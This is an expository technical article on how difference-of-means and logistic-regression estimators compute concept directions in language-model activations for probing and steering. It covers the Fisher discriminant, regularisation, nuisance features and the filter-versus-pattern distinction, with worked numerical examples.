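# Difference of Means and Logistic Regression as Estimators of Concept Directions

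## Concept directions, their two uses, and the problem of context

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that represents one concept, such as the truth of a statement or the sentiment of a review. To find one, researchers run the model on examples that have the concept and examples that lack it, record the model's internal activations, and compute a vector along which the two classes differ. They can then use the vector to detect the concept in new text, or to steer the model towards or away from it.

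Two methods of computing the vector, called estimators, are common. Difference of means subtracts the average of the negative class from the average of the positive class. Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, learns a weight for each internal number to tell the classes apart, and the list of weights serves as the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that difference of means depends only on the two class averages, while logistic regression fits all the training examples. The two estimators can produce quite different directions from the same data.

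### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as reading the current vector, doing its computation and adding the result back to the vector. Researchers call the running sum at each token the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 8,192 numbers.

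For example, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a dataset of statements built from a single template, "The city of X is in Y". It covers cities with more than 500,000 people and has one true statement (such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan") and one false statement (such as "The city of Baghdad is in China") for each.

A model produces an activation at every layer for every token of a statement, so researchers must choose which one to record. To choose, Marks and Tegmark had the model label "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE. They then copied activations one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and noted which copies shifted the label towards TRUE. The influential activations were at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and where the model gives its answer. By the end of the statement, the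 model has processed all of it but has not yet answered. For LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, they used the activation at the closing full stop in layer 15.

Each statement is now a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If truth corresponds to a direction, changing a false statement to a true one moves the point in roughly the same direction, whichever city the statement names.

This idea generalizes to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. For instance, some models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The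 weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat any failure as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every such claim.

The definition of a feature alone can determine how well a linear classifier detects it. In a small network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when distinguishing "my" pieces from "your" pieces. Likewise, "the truth direction" of a model is shorthand for a vector computed at a particular layer and token from a particular set of statements.

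### Reading and steering

Reading projects an activation h onto a direction w by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a single score, w·h. A direction used this way is called a probe. A good truth probe gives "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" a higher score than "The city of Baghdad is in China".

Steering replaces h with h + aw while the model is running, where a sets the strength of the added term, and the remaining layers compute from the altered activation. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, also multiply aw by the length of h, so that a measures the size of the added term relative to the activation. In the cities example, steering means adding the truth direction at the end of a false statement and checking whether the model now labels the statement true.

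The two operations are only loosely connected. Steering changes the score from w·h to w·h + a‖w‖², so a positive push along any nonzero vector w, even a random one, raises the score on w. Whether the model's output changes depends on what the later layers compute from the steered activation. Similarly, a high score shows that the activation carries information about the concept, but not whether anything downstream uses it. Lee and colleagues call these the formation and the use of a representation, and criticize much of the literature for conflating them.

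In the simplest picture, truth has its own axis in activation space, at right angles to the axes for everything else. A statement's position along that axis would indicate how true it is, and moving its activation along the axis would change its truth and nothing else. This is why one might expect the same vector to work for both reading and steering.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how much of this picture holds in a real model's final layer. They distinguish three meanings of "linear representation": that differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" all lie along one line, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. Their analysis gives each concept one vector for measurement, in the space of output words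 (a difference like "queen" minus "king"), and another for intervention, in the space of input contexts (a difference like "She is the" minus "He is the").

The two vectors coincide only under a special rule for measuring lengths and angles, which Park and colleagues call a causal inner product. The directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, are at right angles under this rule, but not necessarily under the ordinary dot product. Lee and colleagues add that the proofs cover only the last layer, whereas most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle of the network.

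In practice, people often use one vector for both. Sadeghi and Becker note that steering methods often reuse a direction that someone found as a probe. People also use steering directions as probes. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) subtracts the activity in responses without a trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), from the activity in responses that show it. It then uses the resulting vector to monitor the trait during a conversation and to increase or suppress it.

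### Context and nuisance features

Context is everything about an input other than the concept, including its topic, wording, format and register. The cities dataset has almost no variety of context, since every statement has the same form and subject. A direction estimated from it might represent truth in general, or something much narrower that happens to coincide with truth in sentences about where cities are.

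Truth appears in very different contexts. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, assembled true and false examples of five kinds. Among the true ones, some are true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), some empirically ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), some by logic, and some only within a story ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). The ethical ones describe conduct that people generally approve of, such as telling a jury the correct information. A direction that still works in contexts absent from its training data is called context-general.

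Context also includes the text around a statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares bare statements with prompts that instruct the model to assess them. Length and layout also matter when monitoring a deployed model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with very long inputs and conversations of many turns.

A nuisance feature is any feature of the context that varies across the examples. Its most important property is whether it correlates with the label. In the Amazon reviews in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), writers refer to themselves ("I", "my", "we") in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones. First-person wording is therefore an independent nuisance feature, because it varies from review to review but is almost unrelated to sentiment. Words like "not" and "never" appear in 64% of negative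 reviews and only 30% of positive ones. This makes negation a confound, which is a nuisance feature that correlates with the concept in the training data. A classifier that only counted negations would do better than chance.

The cities dataset contains both kinds of nuisance. The country a statement names is an independent nuisance by design. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones, so that statements ending in "China" would not be true more often than the rest. An independent nuisance can still account for much of the variation in the activations. When Marks and Tegmark recorded activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the main axes of variation sometimes reflected the word itself, with the "China" statements clustering together whether true or false.

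In this dataset, truth is confounded with plausibility. The correlation between whether a statement about cities is true and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text is 0.85. Inserting "not" reverses the relation, and the correlation across the negated statements is −0.63. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the sentence false. A direction that tracked plausibility would look like a truth direction on the original statements but point the wrong way on the negated ones.

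Whether a feature is independent or a confound depends on the dataset. Klein shows this by resampling reviews so that first-person wording goes with one sentiment 90% of the time, which turns an independent feature into a confound without changing any review.

### Held-out data and AUROC

Researchers test a probe on held-out data, meaning examples they did not use to fit it. These examples can come from the same source as the fitting data or from a new context, and the two tests are quite different. Marks and Tegmark run both. They fit each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and score it on the remaining 20%. They also score it on whole datasets with different topics or sentence forms, such as Spanish words and their English meanings, or comparisons between numbers.

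*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) makes the same split for a probe that detects high-stakes situations. The probe is trained on single messages written by an AI model, such as a request for help designing a park (low stakes) or assessing the risk of a dam failing (high stakes). One test set contains more messages of this kind, and the other contains real multi-turn conversations.

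Testing a probe on new examples from the same source cannot show which feature it has picked up, because a confound in the training data is also in the test data. Marks and Tegmark raised this concern about earlier truth probes, which failed on sentences containing "not" and so might have found "other features that correlate with truth on their training data". A new context exposes the problem only if it breaks the correlation between the confound and the concept, as negation does for plausibility and truth. Statements about translations would not separate those two, because truth and probability correlate even more strongly among them than among the statements about cities.

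The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones score 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.9, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe mostly ranks negative examples above positive ones, as a plausibility score would tend to do on the negated city statements.

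AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it suitable for comparing estimators. Accuracy requires a threshold above which a statement counts as true, and Bajwa and Poesio point out that no threshold is comparable across the two estimators, because logistic-regression scores centre on zero while raw projections onto a difference of means do not.

A score can have a perfect AUROC for a concept and still depend on something else, as Klein shows with an example. Suppose one score is 1 for every positive review and 0 for every negative one, and a second score adds 0.5 to the first whenever the review contains no negation. On the second score, positive reviews get at least 1 and negative reviews at most 0.5, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But changing "doesn't work" to "fails" in a negative review raises the second score, even though the opinion is the same.

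### Where the comparison began

The comparison of the two estimators began with work on steering. Li and colleagues wanted to make a model answer questions more truthfully. They saw two natural choices of direction, the weight vector of a trained probe and the vector joining the means of the true and false classes, and called steering along the second "mass mean shift". Marks and Tegmark then used the same difference of means as a probe as well, under the name mass-mean.

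Choosing between the estimators raises three questions. Which estimator's direction includes nuisance features, and does the answer change when those features correlate with the label? Which direction still separates the classes in a context it was not fitted on? Which direction changes the model's output when added to its activations?

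## How each estimator computes its direction

Both estimators start from a set of activations, each labeled 1 if its example has the concept and 0 if not. They differ in how much each activation affects the direction.

### Difference of means

Let μ⁺ be the average activation of the positive examples and μ⁻ the average of the negative ones. The difference of means is

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

There is nothing to train and no setting to choose, and both classes get equal say even if one has more examples.

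Steering datasets often come in matched pairs. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses 250 multiple-choice questions per behaviour, such as a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. It runs each question twice, once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the patient one, so δ is the average of the 250 differences within pairs. Bajwa and Poesio point out that the subtraction cancels whatever the members of a pair share, which here is the question. Shuffling the pairs would not change the class averages or δ, so pairing helps only because it puts the same questions in both classes.

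### Logistic regression

Logistic regression converts a score into a probability that the example is positive:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The number b, called the intercept, shifts the threshold. Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise a loss, which Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, write as

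J = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (α/2)‖w‖²

The sum runs over the n training examples, and yᵢ is the label of example i. For a true statement, a predicted probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The last term is the L2 penalty, which discourages long weight vectors and does not apply to the intercept.

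Papers choose α in different ways. Software often takes C = 1/(αn) instead, so a large C means a weak penalty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) sets C to 1. Mehrafarin and Konstas try eight values of α, from 0.0001 to 1,000, and keep the one with the best AUROC on held-out questions. *RAPTOR* (2026) also tunes the penalty on validation data, then uses the weights as a steering direction.

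At the minimum of the loss, its gradient with respect to w is zero, which gives

αw = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

The weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the training activations. Each activation's weight is equal in size to the error in its predicted probability, with a plus sign for positive examples and a minus sign for negative ones. A true statement with p = 0.99 has weight 0.01, one near the boundary with p = 0.6 has weight 0.4, and a misclassified one with p = 0.1 has weight 0.9. In δ, by contrast, every positive example has the same weight, as does every negative one. An activation far on the correct side of the boundary influences δ as much as any other, but hardly affects the logistic-regression direction.

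The length of δ is the distance between the class averages, in the units of the activations, whereas the length of w depends on the penalty. Before steering with w, Herbster and colleagues rescale it so that its length matches the gap between the classes along its direction. They also use the intercept, which δ lacks, to decide which tokens to steer.

### Plenty of data: the Fisher discriminant

The two estimators have a simple relationship when each class follows a Gaussian distribution, the two distributions share a covariance matrix Σ, and data are unlimited. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds that an activation h belongs to the positive class:

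log [P(positive | h) / P(negative | h)] = δᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

The Gaussian density of each class contributes a term that is quadratic in h. These terms are equal when the covariance is shared, so they cancel and leave a linear function. Logistic regression assumes exactly this form, with log-odds equal to w·h + b. Because the true probabilities minimise the average log loss, logistic regression without a penalty recovers

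w = Σ⁻¹δ

This is the Fisher discriminant, which R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936. Marks and Tegmark prove the link in an appendix. They whiten the data, changing coordinates so that each class has the same spread in every direction. In those coordinates the best classifier points from one class mean to the other, and converting back to the original coordinates gives Σ⁻¹δ. They state the theorem for weight vectors of length one, but it is exact only when the length is unconstrained, because fixing the length acts like a penalty.

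A two-dimensional example shows how far Σ⁻¹ can turn the direction. Suppose the class means differ by 2 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, so δ = (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Up to scale, the Fisher discriminant is (1, −0.8). The second coordinate gets almost as much weight as the first, even though its class means are equal. This is because subtracting it removes much of the noise in the first coordinate. The AUROC rises from 0.92 along δ to 0.99 along the Fisher discriminant. No other score could have a higher AUROC on these data, as Sadeghi and Becker note for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance.

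If the activations spread equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the Fisher discriminant points along δ. The estimators then give the same direction, however much the classes overlap.

Marks and Tegmark use two versions of the mass-mean probe. The plain probe scores an activation h as δ·h, and the corrected probe scores it as δᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance of the training activations after subtracting each one's class mean. They use the corrected probe when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, because Σ then describes the test data too. On any other dataset they use the plain probe. Activations for statements about Spanish words may not vary in the same way as those for statements about cities, so a correction fitted to one dataset could make the probe less accurate on the other.

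As a result, the accuracy they report for mass-mean probing on the dataset it was fitted to is the accuracy of a Fisher discriminant. They test δ itself as a probe only on other datasets. They treat the correction as an adjustment to the decision boundary, and δ as the candidate for the direction that represents truth.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

Most concept directions come from far fewer examples than the theorem assumes. Herbster and colleagues fit an honesty direction on 50 scenarios, each with one honest and one dishonest response. This gives 100 activations, each with 8,192 coordinates in Llama-3.3-70B.

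With so few examples, the estimate of Σ has no inverse, so Σ⁻¹δ cannot be computed. The deviations of 100 activations from their two class means span at most 98 dimensions, and the estimated variance is zero in all the others.

Logistic regression has a different problem. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that when dimensions greatly outnumber examples, some linear classifier almost certainly separates the training classes perfectly. Requiring w·hᵢ to equal a chosen value for each of 100 examples gives 100 equations in 8,192 unknown weights, which generally have many solutions. This holds even if the labels are random, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the direction represents the concept.

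Once w separates the classes, doubling its length moves every predicted probability closer to its label and lowers the loss. Without a penalty, the loss therefore has no minimum, and training makes w longer indefinitely. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that its direction nevertheless settles down. Under gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of the loss, w turns towards the maximum-margin separator. This is the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. With labels of +1 and −1, it is the solution of

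minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·hᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

This happens because each example influences the next step through its error yᵢ − pᵢ, which is about e^(−m) for an example with score m on the correct side. If two examples have scores of 5 and 10, the one nearer the boundary has about 150 times as much influence. Doubling the length of w makes the scores 10 and 20, and the ratio becomes about 22,000. As w grows, its direction comes to depend only on the examples closest to the boundary.

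The direction of w converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance between them typically shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Halving the remaining distance means roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A run that stops when the loss looks small can therefore end well short of the maximum-margin direction.

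The theorem applies only to plain gradient descent, and adaptive methods such as Adam can lead to a different limit. Treating the intercept as an extra weight, on a coordinate that always equals 1, includes it in the weight vector whose length is minimised, which shifts the solution slightly.

An explicit penalty gives a similar result without depending on the training algorithm. Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Rosset and colleagues that, on separable data, the penalised solution tends to the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. With a penalty of fixed size, the solution generally points in a different direction.

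### The regularised family

Adding a positive number λ to the diagonal of Σ makes it invertible again. Sadeghi and Becker use this to define a family of directions:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix. The formula takes the component of δ along each principal axis of the within-class spread and divides it by e + λ, where e is the variance along that axis. When λ is small, axes with little spread get far more weight than axes with a lot. When λ is much larger than every variance, all components are divided by nearly the same number, so the resulting direction is nearly the same as that of δ.

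In the two-dimensional example, the family is (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)) up to scale. The second weight is −0.8 at λ = 0, −0.4 at λ = 1 and −0.1 at λ = 7, and it tends to zero as λ grows.

Whether a given λ is large depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. At λ = τ, the estimated covariance and a spherical one get equal weight. At the layers they study, τ is about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so λ = 1 would give nearly δ in LLaMA and almost the full covariance correction in Gemma. The family is equivalent to regularised discriminant analysis, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 1989.

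With plenty of data, the small-λ end of the family is the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker show that when there are fewer examples than dimensions, it is the part of δ orthogonal to every within-class deviation in the training set. This direction separates the training examples perfectly, giving all the positive ones the same score and all the negative ones a different score. New examples will also deviate in directions that the training set did not contain, so they may not separate as well.

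The maximum-margin separator coincides with this direction if the intercept is free and all the training examples are equally close to the boundary. Both are then the shortest weight vector that gives each class its own constant score. Otherwise they differ, which is why Sadeghi and Becker do not extend their conclusions beyond the family to every trained probe.

Ridge regression always belongs to the family. It fits the labels 1 and 0 directly with w·h + b, minimising half the average squared error plus (α/2)‖w‖². Setting the gradient to zero and eliminating b gives

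(T + αI)w = c

where T is the covariance matrix of all the activations together and c is the covariance between the activations and the label. Let π be the share of positive examples. Then

c = π(1 − π)δ and T = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ

The second equation splits the total spread into the spread within classes and the spread due to the gap between their means. Substituting both and moving the δδᵀ term to the right-hand side gives

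(Σ + αI)w = π(1 − π)(1 − δ·w)δ

The factor multiplying δ on the right-hand side is a scalar, so w points along (Σ + αI)⁻¹δ. The penalty α plays the role of λ, and the result does not assume that the classes are Gaussian.

Penalised logistic regression belongs to the family too when the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance and data are unlimited. In that case, integrating by parts turns the zero-gradient condition into

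(vΣ + αI)w = rδ

where v is the average of p(1 − p) over the data and r is a positive number. The direction is therefore (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ with λ = α/v. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, λ is at least 4α. It is larger when the classes are easy to separate, because the predicted probabilities are then close to 0 or 1 and v is small. For real activations and finite samples this is only an approximation, but it explains why the same penalty can produce nearly δ on one dataset and something far from it on another.

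### Strong penalties and standardised activations

With a very strong penalty, logistic regression points along δ whatever the distribution of the activations. The penalty forces w towards zero, so the scores w·h hardly vary and the fitted probability of every example approaches π, the share of positives. Putting pᵢ = π into the zero-gradient condition gives

αw ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − π)hᵢ = π(1 − π)δ

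When all errors within a class are equal, the weighted sum of activations reduces to a difference of class averages. For balanced classes, w ≈ δ/(4α).

If the classes are balanced and gradient descent starts from w = 0 and b = 0, every predicted probability is initially 1/2 and the first step is along δ, the difference of means. On separable data without a penalty, further training slowly turns w towards the maximum-margin separator. Stopping early has much the same effect as a stronger penalty.

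Many researchers standardise the activations before fitting, which changes this limit. Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation s. Mehrafarin and Konstas do this so that the penalty applies equally to all coordinates and a few with high variance do not dominate. Bajwa and Poesio also standardise before fitting logistic regression, and they use a penalty strength of 10.

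To use the resulting weights on ordinary activations, one has to convert them back. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does so by dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate, which leaves every score unchanged apart from a constant that the intercept absorbs. Standardising turns the gap between the class means in coordinate j into δⱼ/sⱼ, so under a strong penalty the weights are proportional to δⱼ/sⱼ. Converting them back divides by sⱼ again:

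wⱼ ∝ δⱼ/sⱼ²

As the penalty grows, the direction from logistic regression on standardised activations, converted back to the original coordinates, approaches the difference of class means δ with each coordinate divided by its variance. For example, if the class means differ by 1 in each of two coordinates with standard deviations 10 and 1, strongly penalised logistic regression on the original activations weights the two equally. After standardisation, the first coordinate gets one hundredth of the weight of the second.

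For ridge regression, standardising the coordinates changes the family of directions to (Σ + λD)⁻¹δ, where D is the diagonal matrix of coordinate variances. As λ approaches zero, the direction still approaches the Fisher discriminant, because rescaling the coordinates does not alter that discriminant. As λ grows, the direction approaches that of D⁻¹δ rather than δ. This corrects for the variance of each coordinate but not for correlations between coordinates.

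Comparing logistic regression on standardised activations with δ from the original ones therefore changes both the estimator and the scaling. Converting the weights back to the original scale does not undo this, because the effect of the penalty still depends on the standardisation. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) converts the weights before comparing directions and acknowledges this dependence.

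### How far apart the directions are in practice

The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The two estimators gave similar directions in one recent steering study. Herbster and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to respond in opposite ways to the same user. For compassion, they contrasted warm and dismissive replies to people in distress. For honesty, they contrasted admitting and concealing a mistake a model had made in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. They averaged the activations over each response, computed both directions at every layer, and averaged the cosine similarity across layers. The average for compassion was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen (an angle of roughly 10 degrees). For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen (about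 37 degrees).

Herbster and colleagues attribute this to overlap. The honest and dishonest activations are harder to separate in Qwen, and when classes overlap, logistic regression rotates its boundary to classify more of the examples correctly. This is consistent with the Gaussian formula, in which overlap raises v, which lowers λ = α/v and moves the direction away from δ. But overlap alone is not sufficient, because if the within-class spread were equal in every direction, the two estimators would give the same direction at any level of overlap. The scale of the activations may also contribute, since Herbster and colleagues used C = 1 for both models, and the same penalty is weaker relative to the spread in a model with larger activations. They did not vary the penalty or the overlap separately, so we cannot tell from four averages which factor matters most.

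Mehrafarin and Konstas found far less agreement. They copied hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning, one at a time, into runs where the model had to answer immediately, then trained probes to predict which states would lead to the correct answer. The classes overlapped considerably, with the probes averaging an AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Across 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and both models, the weight vectors lay far from δ.

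They also multiplied each weight vector by the covariance matrix of the activations. The product, which measures how strongly each coordinate varies with the probe's score, had a median cosine similarity of 0.99 with δ, but only 0.30 with the weight vector in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen. A Fisher discriminant would behave the same way, since multiplying Σ⁻¹δ by the total covariance gives a multiple of δ. The low similarities are therefore expected from probes that correct for within-class spread, and do not suggest a failed fit. Overlap may not be the only reason for the contrast with Herbster and colleagues, since these probes also used standardised activations and a tuned penalty.

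Sadeghi and Becker report similar angles without training a classifier. The cosine similarity between δ and the probe end of their family is between 0.25 and 0.46 for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They also use the family to find where reading and steering each work best.

The estimators also differ in how much their results change with the sample. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* splits its topics in half twenty times and compares the directions computed from the two halves. With last-token activations from English text in a model called E2B, the average cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.86 for difference of means and 0.52 for logistic regression. With activations averaged over tokens, the figures are 0.72 and 0.18. Neither estimator is stable in Yoruba, where the figures are 0.11 and −0.02.

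This is partly because δ requires only two averages, while logistic regression also depends on the spread and correlations of thousands of coordinates, which are hard to estimate from small samples. But the size of the gap may depend on the set-up, since the comparison used one fixed penalty and layers that were not chosen to make the probe stable. A stronger penalty would make logistic regression rely less on the correlations.

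## Nuisance features that vary independently of the concept

The direction found by logistic regression differs from δ when activation coordinates are correlated within a class. Nuisance features are one source of these correlations, because a feature with its own direction in activation space changes many coordinates together.

Marks and Tegmark describe the simplest case, in which a model represents truth along one direction and another feature along a direction that is not orthogonal to it. The other feature varies across statements independently of whether they are true. Suppose naming China moves the activation partly along the truth direction. In the cities dataset, a statement that names China is no more likely to be true than any other, but it would score higher on the truth direction than a statement about Japan with the same truth value. Some false statements about China might even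 score higher than true ones about Japan.

The difference of means cancels the nuisance feature because true and false statements contain the same amount of it on average. The feature can still vary more in one class than in the other, since only the averages have to match.

When the direction of a nuisance feature overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weight vector until the nuisance feature hardly affects the score. The tilt helps separate true statements from false ones, but the weights no longer point along the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark present this as a weakness of logistic regression for finding feature directions. They add that overlapping directions may be typical of deep networks. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles.

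### A two-dimensional example

Let the concept lie along the first axis, with class means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that δ = (2, 0). A nuisance feature lies along (0.6, 0.8), at 53° to the concept. Its strength in each example is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, whatever the class. Each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 0.25. The within-class covariance, with a semicolon between rows, is

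Σ = 4 × [0.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64] + 0.25 × I = [1.69, 1.92; 1.92, 2.81]

The Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹δ is then proportional to (2.81, −1.92), which points 34° away from the concept direction. If the noise and the nuisance are Gaussian and the classes are balanced, it classifies about 95% of new examples correctly. The difference of means points exactly along the concept direction but classifies about 78% correctly.

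The Fisher discriminant separates the classes better than the concept direction because the scores along it vary less within each class. Along the concept direction, the class means are 2 apart and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1.3, mostly because of the nuisance. Along the Fisher discriminant, the means are only 1.65 apart, but the standard deviation falls to 0.51.

Without noise, a positive example with a nuisance strength of −2 has the activation (1, 0) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.2, −1.6). The first coordinate is negative, so δ puts the example in the wrong class. Its Fisher score is 2.81 × (−0.2) + (−1.92) × (−1.6) = 2.51, which is positive and therefore correct. The second coordinate carries no information about the class on its own, but it indicates how much of the nuisance is present and therefore how much to subtract from the first coordinate.

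The inverse has a simple form when there is one nuisance feature, with variance s² along a unit vector n, and noise of variance σ² in every direction:

Σ⁻¹δ = (1/σ²) [δ − (s²/(s² + σ²)) (n·δ) n]

The Fisher discriminant is therefore δ minus a fraction of its component along the nuisance. In the example, the fraction is 4/4.25, or 94%. If the nuisance is at right angles to the concept, n·δ is zero and the two estimators give the same direction, however strong the nuisance is.

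Changing only the strength of the nuisance in the example gives these results:

| Standard deviation of nuisance | Angle between Fisher discriminant and concept | Accuracy of δ | Accuracy of Fisher discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 16° | 96% | 96% |
| 1 | 28° | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 34° | 78% | 95% |
| 4 | 36° | 66% | 95% |

As the nuisance grows, the Fisher discriminant approaches the direction perpendicular to the nuisance, which is 37° from the concept direction, and loses only about three points of accuracy. The difference of means stays aligned with the concept direction, but its accuracy falls towards chance.

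The tilt comes entirely from the correlation between the coordinates. Shuffling each coordinate separately within each class preserves the class means but removes the correlation. A classifier fitted to the shuffled data would give the second coordinate no weight, so its weight vector would point along the concept direction.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, derive the same kind of tilt from the objective of logistic regression. They compare two weight vectors that give each class the same average score, and prove that the one whose scores vary less within each class has the higher expected log likelihood. The log likelihood is a concave function of the score, so shifting a score in one direction loses more than an equal shift in the other direction gains, and extra spread lowers the average. They prove a similar result for maximum-margin classifiers, with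 an added condition on the lengths of the weight vectors. This second result is relevant to Marks and Tegmark's scenario, which assumes separable classes.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroimaging researchers encountered this problem before language model researchers did. They train classifiers on recordings from many sensors or brain locations, but the largest weights don't necessarily show where the brain performs a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who used the weights as a map could cut the wrong tissue.

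In the simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first isolates the brain signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second sensor records no brain signal.

Haufe and colleagues call such a weight vector a filter. A filter w estimates the strength of a signal from the data, as w·h. A pattern a describes how the signal appears in the data:

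h = as + noise

where s is the strength of the signal. For a concept with two classes, the pattern is the displacement from one class mean to the other, which is δ.

Every filter has a corresponding pattern, on the assumption that the noise is uncorrelated with the filter's score. To find it, one computes the covariance of each coordinate with the score, which is proportional to Tw, where T is the covariance matrix of all the activations together. Since T = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, the Fisher discriminant gives

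TΣ⁻¹δ = δ + π(1 − π)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)δ

The factor δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is a single number, so the right-hand side is a multiple of δ. Sadeghi and Becker use this identity to explain why the best direction for reading a concept need not be the best one for steering. In the two-dimensional example, T is [2.69, 1.92; 1.92, 2.81], and multiplying it by (2.81, −1.92) gives (3.87, 0). The second coordinate is zero because the concept does not change it.

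Mehrafarin and Konstas cite Haufe and colleagues to show that a classifier's weights also cancel noise, so they build the directions they use to change a model's answers from average activations, not probe weights. Haufe and colleagues note that the identity is exact for the Fisher discriminant and ordinary least squares, but not for classifiers with a penalty or another loss, such as logistic regression.

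The conversion also requires a filter that suppresses the nuisance well. In the example, converting δ as if it were a filter gives the pattern (2.69, 1.92), which is 36° from the concept, towards the nuisance. This happens because the score δ·h contains so much of the nuisance that every coordinate the nuisance affects varies with the score. It therefore makes sense to convert classifier weights into a pattern, but not δ, which is already a pattern.

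The size of a coordinate's weight is therefore no evidence of whether the concept changes that coordinate. Suppose two coordinates each have a within-class variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. If the class means differ by 2 in the first coordinate and 1.6 in the second, the Fisher discriminant gives the second coordinate zero weight. If they differ by 2 and 1, the second weight is negative, even though the concept raises that coordinate. Ranking neurons by the size of their probe weights can thus miss neurons that the concept changes and select others that it does not.

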